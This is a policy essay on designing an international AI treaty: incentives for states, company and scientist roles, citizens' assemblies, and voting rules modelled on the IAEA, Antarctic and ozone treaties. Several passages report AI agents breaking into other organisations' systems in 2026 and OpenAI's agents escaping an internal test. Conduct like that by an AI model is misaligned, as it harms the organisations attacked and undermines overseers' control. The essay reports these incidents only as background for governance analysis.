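A government may keep a rule because it thinks the rule is good for its people, gets something in return, or fears a penalty. Nigeria's decision in 1968 looks mostly like consent. The ozone fund offered payment, and the restrictions on trade with non-parties applied pressure. Decisions usually mix these motives, as China's did in 1991, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed.

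Paying governments worked especially well for ozone because it could change what they wanted. Once a factory had switched to a substitute, its owners had little reason to go back to CFCs. A country that gave up frontier training would have no equivalent substitute, and training might become more tempting as chips got cheaper. The founding states would have to keep paying, perhaps more each year, and a country that had joined only for the money could threaten to leave whenever the payments came up for renewal.

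Some incentives would give states a stronger reason to stay in the agreement. The MIRI draft offers access to computing power inside a member country, which a poorer country would find useful and would lose by leaving. But the offer has to be reliable, and after the June order to Anthropic, other governments have reason to doubt such promises.

Pressure works best when outsiders depend on the coalition and the coalition can see what they do. An AI coalition could refuse chips to a country that would not admit inspectors to a data centre. But it could not easily tell whether officials in a busy port were searching hard for smuggled chips or just filling in forms. Those searches depend more on whether the government itself believes in the rule, so transit countries are among the outsiders most worth consulting early, even if they have no AI companies.

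Consulting a country about a treaty doesn't guarantee that it will sign. India was consulted for years in Geneva and still refused to sign a treaty that many other countries accepted because it made them safer. Founders would do better to ask transit and host countries what burdens enforcement would place on them and what they would want in exchange, and then change the draft accordingly.

The states that draft an AI agreement could also set a date for reopening the text. The founders of the Montreal Protocol scheduled their first review for 1990, which gave China and India an early opportunity to bargain. An AI agreement would probably need its first review within a year, before states outside it had built data centres or supply chains that depended on being free to ignore it.

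## What part firms, scientists and citizens should have

Any training run that governments agree to stop will be in a company's data centre. Companies own most of the computing power and employ most of the people who know how the newest models behave, so they can contribute to a negotiation and perhaps have a claim to take part. Scientists can claim a part because of their knowledge, and citizens can do so because frontier AI could affect them.

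### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. He explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had carried out break-ins that summer, and that both companies had promised to secure the models better. He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

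Four people briefed the Council as invited experts, without a vote. Yoshua Bengio of the UN's Scientific Panel spoke first and Sam Altman second. A photograph in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) shows that Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue joined by video.

Altman asked for common standards for testing models, judging their risks and keeping people in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also wanted incidents to be reported quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports Altman's view that the standards should not lock in the position of today's leading companies. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of the speech, *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, governments would decide how to write the standards into law.

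*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for much stricter rules. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, and they would have to carry liability insurance. Governments would license frontier AI, as they license medicines and nuclear plants.

Delangue asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. In July OpenAI's agents had taken about 17,600 actions against his company's systems, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought the biggest risk was "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and recommended more open-source AI as a remedy.

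Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows that all four speakers favoured better incident reporting. On other subjects, the two companies' requests suited their businesses. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the proposed standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a need for approval. Hugging Face would gain if more people used open models. Altman and Delangue may still be right, but a government should expect companies to give advice that suits their businesses, and should look for other advice as well.

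The choice of guests also affected what the Council heard. The day before, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was likely to speak and that other Chinese companies had invitations, according to *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026). But none of the four briefers came from a Chinese company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had opposed Amodei's call for a slower pace, did not brief the Council either.

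Hosts of earlier UN Security Council debates on AI chose different briefers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the Council in 2023, but the briefers in September 2025 were the UN secretary-general and two scientists, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

Some governments wanted to limit companies' role. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's Ed Miliband said that governments' first duty was to protect people and that they could not "outsource" this duty "to private companies", though he wanted governments to work with industry. Russia's representative said that dialogue on AI had to be intergovernmental, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

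### The case for a formal seat

A company cannot become a party to a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil agreement between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract, so Britain could not rely on it as a treaty after Iran nationalised the company's business. But states can let companies attend negotiations, propose wording and even vote in an organisation that a treaty creates.

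In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation whose members would include states, large AI companies, research institutions and civil society groups. Governments could veto its basic ethical standards. The organisation would begin with the one aim she thinks every state could share, preventing a global catastrophe caused by AI.

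Her first argument is that states already find these companies very hard to regulate. She compares them to medieval lords, who held land and soldiers that the king needed. The companies' technical knowledge is also useful. If negotiators want to cap the computing power used to train a model, someone has to tell them how a developer might split one training run into several smaller ones to stay under the limit.

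Her second argument is about speed. When governments are hostile to each other, engineers from rival companies may agree on technical standards, as they do at the IEEE, a professional body that writes many of them. The argument is less convincing for limits on development. Companies agree on a standard for wireless internet because it lets all of them sell more equipment, whereas a cap on training would stop some of them from selling what they had planned to build.

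Bayer also thinks that formal membership would bring lobbying into the open. But companies have other ways to reach governments. The day after the Council meeting, Trump and Xi attended a White House dinner with Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. A seat would put some of a company's requests on the record, but the company could still lobby at events like this dinner. To bring such lobbying into the open, negotiators would need a rule that companies publish their meetings and written proposals, which could also apply to companies with no seat.

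The organisation would make contracts with companies. It would keep a register of the most capable APIs, the access points through which other software uses an AI model. Providers would promise to follow basic standards and enforce them on their users, and member states could have anyone who broke the standards cut off. Companies would therefore have obligations, which is one reason to consult them. But the contracts would do little about the kind of accident that led to the Council meeting, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The contracts would also not cover open models that people run on their own machines.

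### The case against

The main worry is capture, where an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. A developer could propose a compute ceiling just above its own next model, or a test so expensive that only the largest companies could afford it. Diplomats might not notice, because they would rely on the same companies to explain the technical details. Bayer accepts that large technology companies already lobby hard enough to capture regulators.

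Nobody elected these companies either, and Altman himself told the Council that companies cannot replace the democratic process. A company is a way for people to do business together, and those people already have governments to represent them. Its owners and employees can vote in their own countries like everyone else, so a company vote in the negotiations would give them a second say. The all-subjected principle therefore doesn't support such a vote, even though a limit would bind developers more tightly than anyone.

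It is also unclear which company could speak for the industry. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Zuckerberg opposed it. Even the supporters had mixed incentives. ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace.

Governments have treated industry differently in other treaties. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires its parties to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. When governments were writing the Chemical Weapons Convention, they worked closely with chemical companies and held trial inspections at working plants, which helped them design checks that did not give away trade secrets, but only states voted on the convention. AI companies are closer to the chemical industry, since most of what they make is useful and inspectors would need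 their help.

This suggests giving companies more duties than rights, because a company with a right to speak can choose what to disclose. A duty to answer, for instance by handing over agent traces after an accident, gives negotiators the knowledge they need without giving companies control over the rules.

### What companies have agreed among themselves

Some people hope that companies can settle limits without governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide which risks from their models would be intolerable. They also promised to publish their plans for staying below those levels before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Four more companies joined later.

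The signatories came from more places than the members of most government coalitions on AI. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, made the model that Hugging Face used in its defence.

The commitments have had mixed results. By late 2025 the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies. That is an achievement for a voluntary promise, since few companies had one before. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises.

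Competition has also weakened some of the policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection. In February 2026, according to Time magazine, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. All four companies whose agents got into other organisations' systems this year had signed in Seoul.

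A joint promise to slow down could keep any one company from falling behind, but it might break the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers may then pay more or get less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. To win, the subscribers must show there was an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion independently.

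Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. A waiver seems sensible for sharing test results or warning a rival about a dangerous flaw. Letting companies set the pace of development privately would be riskier, because an agreement to slow down can protect them from competition as well as the public from danger.

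Governments could avoid most of this difficulty by imposing the limit themselves, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. They could also supervise the talks. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already offers some antitrust protection to companies that cooperate under a plan the government has approved. But a US waiver would not protect a company from European or Chinese competition authorities, so a worldwide slowdown would still need several governments to agree to it.

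### Voting employers and paying telephone companies

The International Labour Organization gives private parties the strongest standing of any large intergovernmental body. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference, and each may vote independently. A new convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. It binds only the states that ratify it, but every government must put it before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year.

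If every delegate voted, governments and workers together could pass a convention that all the employers opposed. The employers could block one if just over a sixth of the government delegates joined them. In 1996 the conference adopted a convention on people who work at home although most employers withheld their support, and fewer than twenty countries have ratified it. In 2012 employers refused to agree on which countries a committee should question about their labour records, because of a dispute over the right to strike, and the committee examined no individual cases that year. Companies with a formal role can evidently obstruct both the writing and the enforcement of rules.

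The ILO's formula would fit frontier AI badly, because every country has employers and workers but very few have a frontier developer. The industry delegate from Barbados would probably come from a bank or a hotel group that uses AI, and would mostly want it to be cheap and reliable. There is also no obvious equivalent of the workers, because the people an engineered epidemic might kill have no organisation like a trade union, with members and elected leaders.

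The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives companies a lower rank of membership than states. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Companies pay a fee, join study groups and help write technical standards, but they cannot vote on the treaties states negotiate, such as the one that divides up radio frequencies. Some companies still get close to the negotiations because governments put their employees on national delegations.

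This arrangement suits AI better, since companies could help design tests while states kept control of the limits. It could also let the chipmaker TSMC join the technical work without forcing anyone to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

A company without a vote can still have a great deal of influence if it sends the most engineers. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries adopt as policy. An AI body with the same structure would need to pay for independent experts from countries without an AI industry.

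### Scientists as advisers

Independent scientists deserve the negotiators' trust more than companies do. Bengio told the Council that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies." Independence is difficult in AI because many leading researchers work for developers or need their models and computing power. The UN's earlier 39-member advisory body on AI, which Guterres set up in 2023, included technology executives along with academics and officials, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

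The treaty on the ozone layer shows how experts with ties to industry can still be useful. Its technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, and they advise on which substitutes are ready and what they would cost. Separate scientific panels assess the damage to the ozone layer. Governments use both kinds of advice to decide how fast to phase the chemicals out. Under an AI treaty, governments could similarly ask company engineers how a cap would work and independent scientists whether a model was dangerous.

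Scientists should stay advisers, because negotiators have to decide how much risk to accept, which is not a scientific question. A panel might estimate that a training run carried a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Someone who hoped a new model would cure their child's illness might disagree with him. More research could improve the panel's estimate, but it could not show which of them was right.

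In his speech, Bengio spoke as an expert when he described what AI agents had done, but he took a political position when he called for licences and compulsory insurance. He is entitled to do that, and he may well be right. He also told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all," which is an argument against leaving those decisions to experts like him.

### What people say they want

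The table shows five surveys from 2025 by the Pew Research Center, the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, Gallup, YouGov and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. YouGov did its survey for ControlAI, another campaign group.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI and 16% more excited than concerned |
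| Melbourne and KPMG | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | 70% thought AI needed regulation |
| Gallup | 3,128 adults in the United States | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly |
| YouGov | 2,344 adults in Britain | 60% would ban the development of AI smarter than humans |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults in the United States | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever |

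These results suggest that limits are more popular than the American government's position implies. They are weaker evidence about any particular limit, because none of the questions asked people to choose a compute ceiling and few people would have known what one was. Campaign groups paid for the two surveys about banning or delaying powerful AI, and may have chosen wording that favoured their cause. Gallup's question is more informative because it mentioned a downside.

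All five surveys came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have made people more worried. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

In the Melbourne survey, 76 per cent wanted international laws on AI, and 71 per cent wanted industry and government to regulate it together. People therefore seem willing to have companies involved, but in YouGov's British survey only 9 per cent trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Pew found that in the median country 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. If the two developer states wrote the rules, neither would have the trust of most people in the median country.

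Three of the five surveys covered only Americans or only Britons. Pew surveyed only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and left out China, Pakistan and every small island state. The Melbourne survey did include China, but it used online panels, which in poorer countries tend to miss villagers and people without internet access. A Congolese farmer with no phone has probably never been asked about frontier AI, although an epidemic could reach her as easily as anyone.

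### Citizens chosen by lottery

A survey records what people think before they have looked into a subject. Citizens' assemblies are meant to correct this. The organisers choose people by lot, give them evidence and time to question experts, and then ask for their recommendations.

In late 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions of AI agents with about 500 people in the United States and India. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones, and they wanted users to be able to approve what an agent did. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere took part. The discussions are of limited help to negotiators because they covered how products should behave, not whether anyone should slow frontier development. Companies are unlikely to sponsor an assembly that might recommend closing their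 largest data centres.

The 2021 Global Assembly is a precedent for something more independent. Its organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss the climate crisis. The members worked online for about 68 hours, with interpreters and local helpers for those who needed them. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but the governments there had no duty to reply, and it seems to have had little effect on the talks.

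In an assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery, strictly in proportion to population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. In principle, the Indian and Chinese members could speak without their governments' permission, though the Chinese members might not feel free to. Barbados would have less than a 1 in 250 chance of getting a member. Such an assembly could therefore supplement a system in which states vote, but small countries would lose much of their influence if it replaced that system.

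A citizens' assembly would probably be most useful on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable or how long people would wait for new medicines in exchange for safer models. Members would need several months to deliberate, so an assembly could not decide whether to stop a training run next week. It could advise on a treaty's purposes before drafting began and again at each review. The treaty could require the parties to publish their reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

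## Voting rules that join a small core to a wide membership

A citizens' assembly could advise on a treaty, but governments would still have to vote on it. Several existing treaties give the strongest states enough control to make joining worthwhile, and most of these also let other members block some changes. Supporters of a small core and supporters of a universal process often leave out this middle option and write as if the votes must belong either to two states or to all 193.

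### Reserved seats on the atomic agency's board

Støre and Belfield both take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI. Every member has one vote in the agency's yearly General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing board each year names to the new board the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22, with a set number from each region.

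The advanced states therefore have 13 seats. No state has a veto, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the 22 elected members could outvote them. Setting the size of the budget needs a two-thirds majority, so the 13 could block it if they voted together.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) shows from the agency's archives that governments have argued about this formula for seventy years. In 1956 India warned that control by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a leading source of uranium, argued that producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. The first board reserved seats for such countries, but an amendment abolished those seats in 1973. The Netherlands could make Belgium's argument today about the chipmaking equipment that AI needs, and South Korea could make it about memory chips.

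African countries had more trouble getting onto the board. South Africa's delegate said the negotiators had informally promised Africa and the Middle East a second elected seat, but in 1957 the General Conference elected only one country from the area. In 1961 it voted to guarantee the area three seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. The board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some governors called "second-class membership". African states won elected seats in 1963, after the guarantee took effect. Countries promised a larger future role in an AI agreement should probably get that promise written into the treaty.

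The most technically advanced state in a region, for which a place is reserved, may not represent its neighbours well. South Africa held Africa's place for years, although its apartheid government could hardly speak for the rest of the continent.

The formula is also very hard to change. The General Conference approved a further enlargement in 1999, but two thirds of the members must accept it individually. By 2025 only 68 had done so, and the number required had risen to 120 because the agency had gained members. Twelve members belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan spent three decades in that position before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference.

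An AI board could borrow the practice of choosing the most advanced members each year, which would let it keep up with the technology without an amendment. But it would need a simpler way to add seats.

### A vote earned by research

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allows any UN member to join, but only some parties can vote. The twelve original signatories have a permanent vote. A country that joins later gets one only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by running a station. New measures need the approval of every voting party.

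Voting parties also have the sole right to appoint inspectors, who may visit any station at any time. Countries still inspect their rivals' stations. In January 2026 American inspectors visited Chinese and Russian stations, among other sites, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

A party without a vote has little protection. If the voting parties amend the treaty, a non-voting party that does not ratify the change within two years is considered to have withdrawn.

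Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, attacked this arrangement at the UN in 1982 and called for a new agreement. Malaysia got the subject onto the General Assembly's agenda the next year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*. Antigua and Barbuda had joined the request, and its delegate opened the debate (United Nations, *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting*, 1983). He pointed out that Antarctic ice affects the climate everywhere and complained that the voting parties met in secret. "Nations have a right to participate in decisions which affect the global community," he said, and Barbados now makes much the same argument about AI.

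He wanted to keep the treaty but bring more countries into its decisions. Opponents thought even that was dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* warned that the UN could undermine one of the most successful agreements since the war. The Assembly unanimously asked for a study, according to the historian Peter Beck, but the UN never took over the continent.

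Malaysia eventually gave up its challenge. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* traces the change up to 2004, when Mahathir recommended joining the treaty. Malaysia joined in 2011, according to YPASM's *Antarctic Treaty System*, and it still has no vote. In the 1950s, India had asked the UN to discuss Antarctica, without success. It later sent expeditions, joined the treaty and gained a vote in 1983 because of its research.

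That route has become less reliable. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) counts 58 parties, 29 of which can vote. In May 2026 Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied for voting rights and failed, because any existing voter can block a newcomer. Russia questioned whether Canada did enough research. Belarus faced doubts about its science too, and it had also supported the invasion of Ukraine, a voting party. Japan, the host, asked the others to judge each application separately, but opposition to one had already become tied to opposition to another.

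An AI treaty that gave states votes for training frontier models would reward what it was supposed to limit. If states instead earned votes by testing models or researching safety, Britain could qualify through its AI Security Institute, and a group of smaller countries might qualify by running a similar institute together. The treaty would have to define the standard and let an independent panel apply it, because otherwise the United States and China could each reject the other's allies.

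### A veto for the authors

The 1963 test ban lets every party vote on amendments but gives a veto to the three states that negotiated it, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Under the rule printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, one third of the parties can force a conference. An amendment binds every party, even those that voted against it, once a majority of all parties, including those three, has approved and ratified it.

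In 1991 the rule helped the United States and Britain prevent a ban on underground tests. Hansard (1991) records that the conference only asked its president to consult on meeting again, and Britain voted against even this. A minister said in Hansard's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* that the government preferred to discuss testing at the Conference on Disarmament, where every member has to agree.

But the rule also protected the other parties. The three founders could not have amended the treaty to allow atmospheric tests again unless a majority of all parties agreed. The MIRI draft treaty lacks this protection, because its Executive Council could loosen a limit by itself.

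### Separate majorities in the ozone treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change how fast they phase out the chemicals it already covers. In 1987, such a change needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. Rich countries used most of the chemicals, so they could block any change. A country that complied by cutting its consumption also lost influence over the result.

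The London amendment of 1990, which UNEP publishes, removed the condition about consumption. The two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a faster timetable on the other. Developing countries got this rule in the same negotiations that created the fund to help them comply.

The procedure is also fairly quick. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* as it now stands, governments must see a proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus before they vote. A decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it. It binds all parties, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

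An AI treaty could divide its decisions in the same way. The parties could adjust the number in a compute cap by vote, while a new kind of restriction would need each state's consent.

A rule like the 1987 one that required the support of states with half the world's AI compute would give the United States a veto by itself, because it has well over half. China could not block anything and would surely refuse to join on those terms. Separate majorities avoid this problem, but someone has to decide which group each country belongs to. The ozone treaty uses consumption per person as one test of whether a country counts as developing for this purpose. An AI treaty could classify states by whether they host a company that has trained a model above some threshold, and review the classification every year.

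### Shared seats

A small board can also represent many countries if several of them share a seat. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for climate and conservation projects in poorer countries, has 32 council seats for more than 180 members. The largest donors each have their own seat, while Barbados shares one with other Caribbean countries. If the council has to vote, a proposal needs support from 60 per cent of the member countries and from countries that together gave 60 per cent of the money.

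The Green Climate Fund's board has 24 seats, half of them for developing countries. Of those twelve, one is reserved for small island states and one for the least developed countries. The countries in each group are far apart but face similar dangers, so they may have more in common than neighbours do. An AI board could reserve a seat for countries whose health systems could not cope with an engineered epidemic.

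Sharing a seat saves money because the group needs only one team that understands the technical papers. But the members have to agree on their representative's position, and a government that disagrees with its group may have no say.

### Proposals for AI

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed giving the most votes to the states with the most AI companies. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* starts from the G20 and adds any other state with a developer above a compute threshold, such as the United Arab Emirates. Developers above the threshold would also be voting members. The states together would have twice as many votes as the companies. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote.

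Suppose there are 20 states and 16 qualifying companies: nine American, five Chinese and one in each of two other countries. If each company has one vote, the states share 32. The United States gets nine, China gets five and the other 18 states get one each. The United States, China and their companies would then have 28 of the 48 votes. The 16 states with no qualifying company would together have a third.

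Counting companies is a poor way to measure importance. If an American developer split in two, it would gain a vote for itself and more for its government, although the danger would be the same. A government could also gain influence by helping more companies to exceed the threshold. The SCSP did not design its forum to cap development, and the forum's rules would be voluntary. The SCSP chose this form because treaties are hard to ratify and many people distrust international institutions. The plan suits a body that recommends common standards better than one that decides how large a training run may be.

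The SCSP plan sets a clear rule for growth, making a state a full member once it hosts a company above the threshold. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could add members only if its existing members agreed. The failed Antarctic applications show how easily other disputes can affect such decisions.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships for groups that would write safety standards. It rates each on legitimacy, expertise and how quickly it could respond to new developments.

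| Membership | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten allied countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad range of countries, as in the standards body ISO | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

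These ratings are judgements, but they seem reasonable. For example, ISO usually revises its standards every five years, which is far too slow for AI. All three groups could work at the same time on different subjects. The United States and China began with incidents when they set up their channel in September.

The allied group would set safety thresholds even though it has the least legitimacy. Choosing a threshold includes deciding how much risk to accept, and exposed countries have the strongest claim to a say in that decision. The allied group could instead work out what models at each threshold can do, and a wider body could choose the threshold.

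### One decision under four rules

Suppose an AI treaty has 100 parties, ten of them developer states. Someone proposes raising the compute cap, and every party entitled to vote does so. The table applies four rules modelled on the treaties above. The board has ten seats for the developer states and 25 elected by the other 90 parties. Under the second rule, only developer states have earned a vote. Under the third, two developer states that founded the treaty have a veto.

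| Rule | Votes needed to raise the cap | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Board with reserved seats | 18 of 35 members | Any 18 members |
| Earned votes | All 10 developer states | Any one developer state |
| Founders' veto | 51 parties, including both founders | Either founder, or any 50 parties |
| Separate majorities | 67 parties, including 6 developer states and 46 others | Any 5 developer states, or any 34 parties |

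The board would probably fail to attract the two leading states, because eighteen elected members could raise or lower the cap against the wishes of all ten developer states. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a board like this for nuclear energy, but that board never had the power to decide how many warheads they could own. The board would not protect affected states very well either. If all ten developer states wanted a dangerous increase, they would need the support of only eight elected members, and 65 countries would have no vote.

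Developer states would most like earned votes, since each could block any change it disliked. The other 90 parties would have to rely on at least one of the ten being cautious. That gives them some protection, but all ten might expect to profit from a higher cap.

The founders' veto has a better chance of satisfying both sides. The United States and China would know that nobody could change the cap without them. If all ten developer states wanted to raise it, they would still need votes from 41 of the other 90 countries, so any 50 of those countries could block them.

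Separate majorities would give affected states the most power to prevent an increase, because the two-thirds requirement means 34 of them could block it. When everyone votes, the requirement for a majority of the 90 adds nothing, since a proposal backed by all ten developer states still needs 57 others to reach two thirds. The majority requirement matters when few of the 90 attend. If only ten did, the developer states would need four of them to reach two thirds, but six for a majority of that group.

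The United States and China might not accept this rule by itself, because six of the other eight developer states could join 61 more parties and change the cap over both countries' objections. Negotiators could solve this by requiring 67 votes and the consent of both countries. Each would keep its veto, and 34 of the other parties could still block an increase that both wanted.

Blocking power helps affected states only if they use it. Voting rules set how many governments must agree to raise the cap, but they can't ensure that any government will oppose an increase. A developer state could offer cheap AI services to countries that supported one, and some governments would want a higher cap anyway because they expect better medicines or faster growth.

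### When the danger grows without a vote

All these rules make the cap hard to change, and that protects people only if an unchanged cap keeps them safe. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, the cap would have to fall at the same rate to hold ability steady. If lowering the cap also required both founders' votes, either founder could let it become steadily looser by refusing.

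The ozone treaty offers a way round this. Its original text, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), would automatically cut consumption to half the 1986 level unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

The founders of an AI treaty could likewise agree at the start that the cap would fall every year unless 67 parties, including both founders, voted to keep it unchanged. Either founder or any 34 parties could then insist on the planned reduction, so the vetoes would favour caution. The United States and China would be harder to persuade because they would be giving up more than under a fixed cap. But they would know the whole schedule before they signed, and no later vote could make it stricter without their agreement.

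A developer state that lost a vote on the cap could still leave the treaty. The IAEA's Statute allows a member to withdraw if it won't accept an amendment, and an AI treaty would almost certainly have a similar exit. The cap might then not cover the country whose training runs most worried the affected states.
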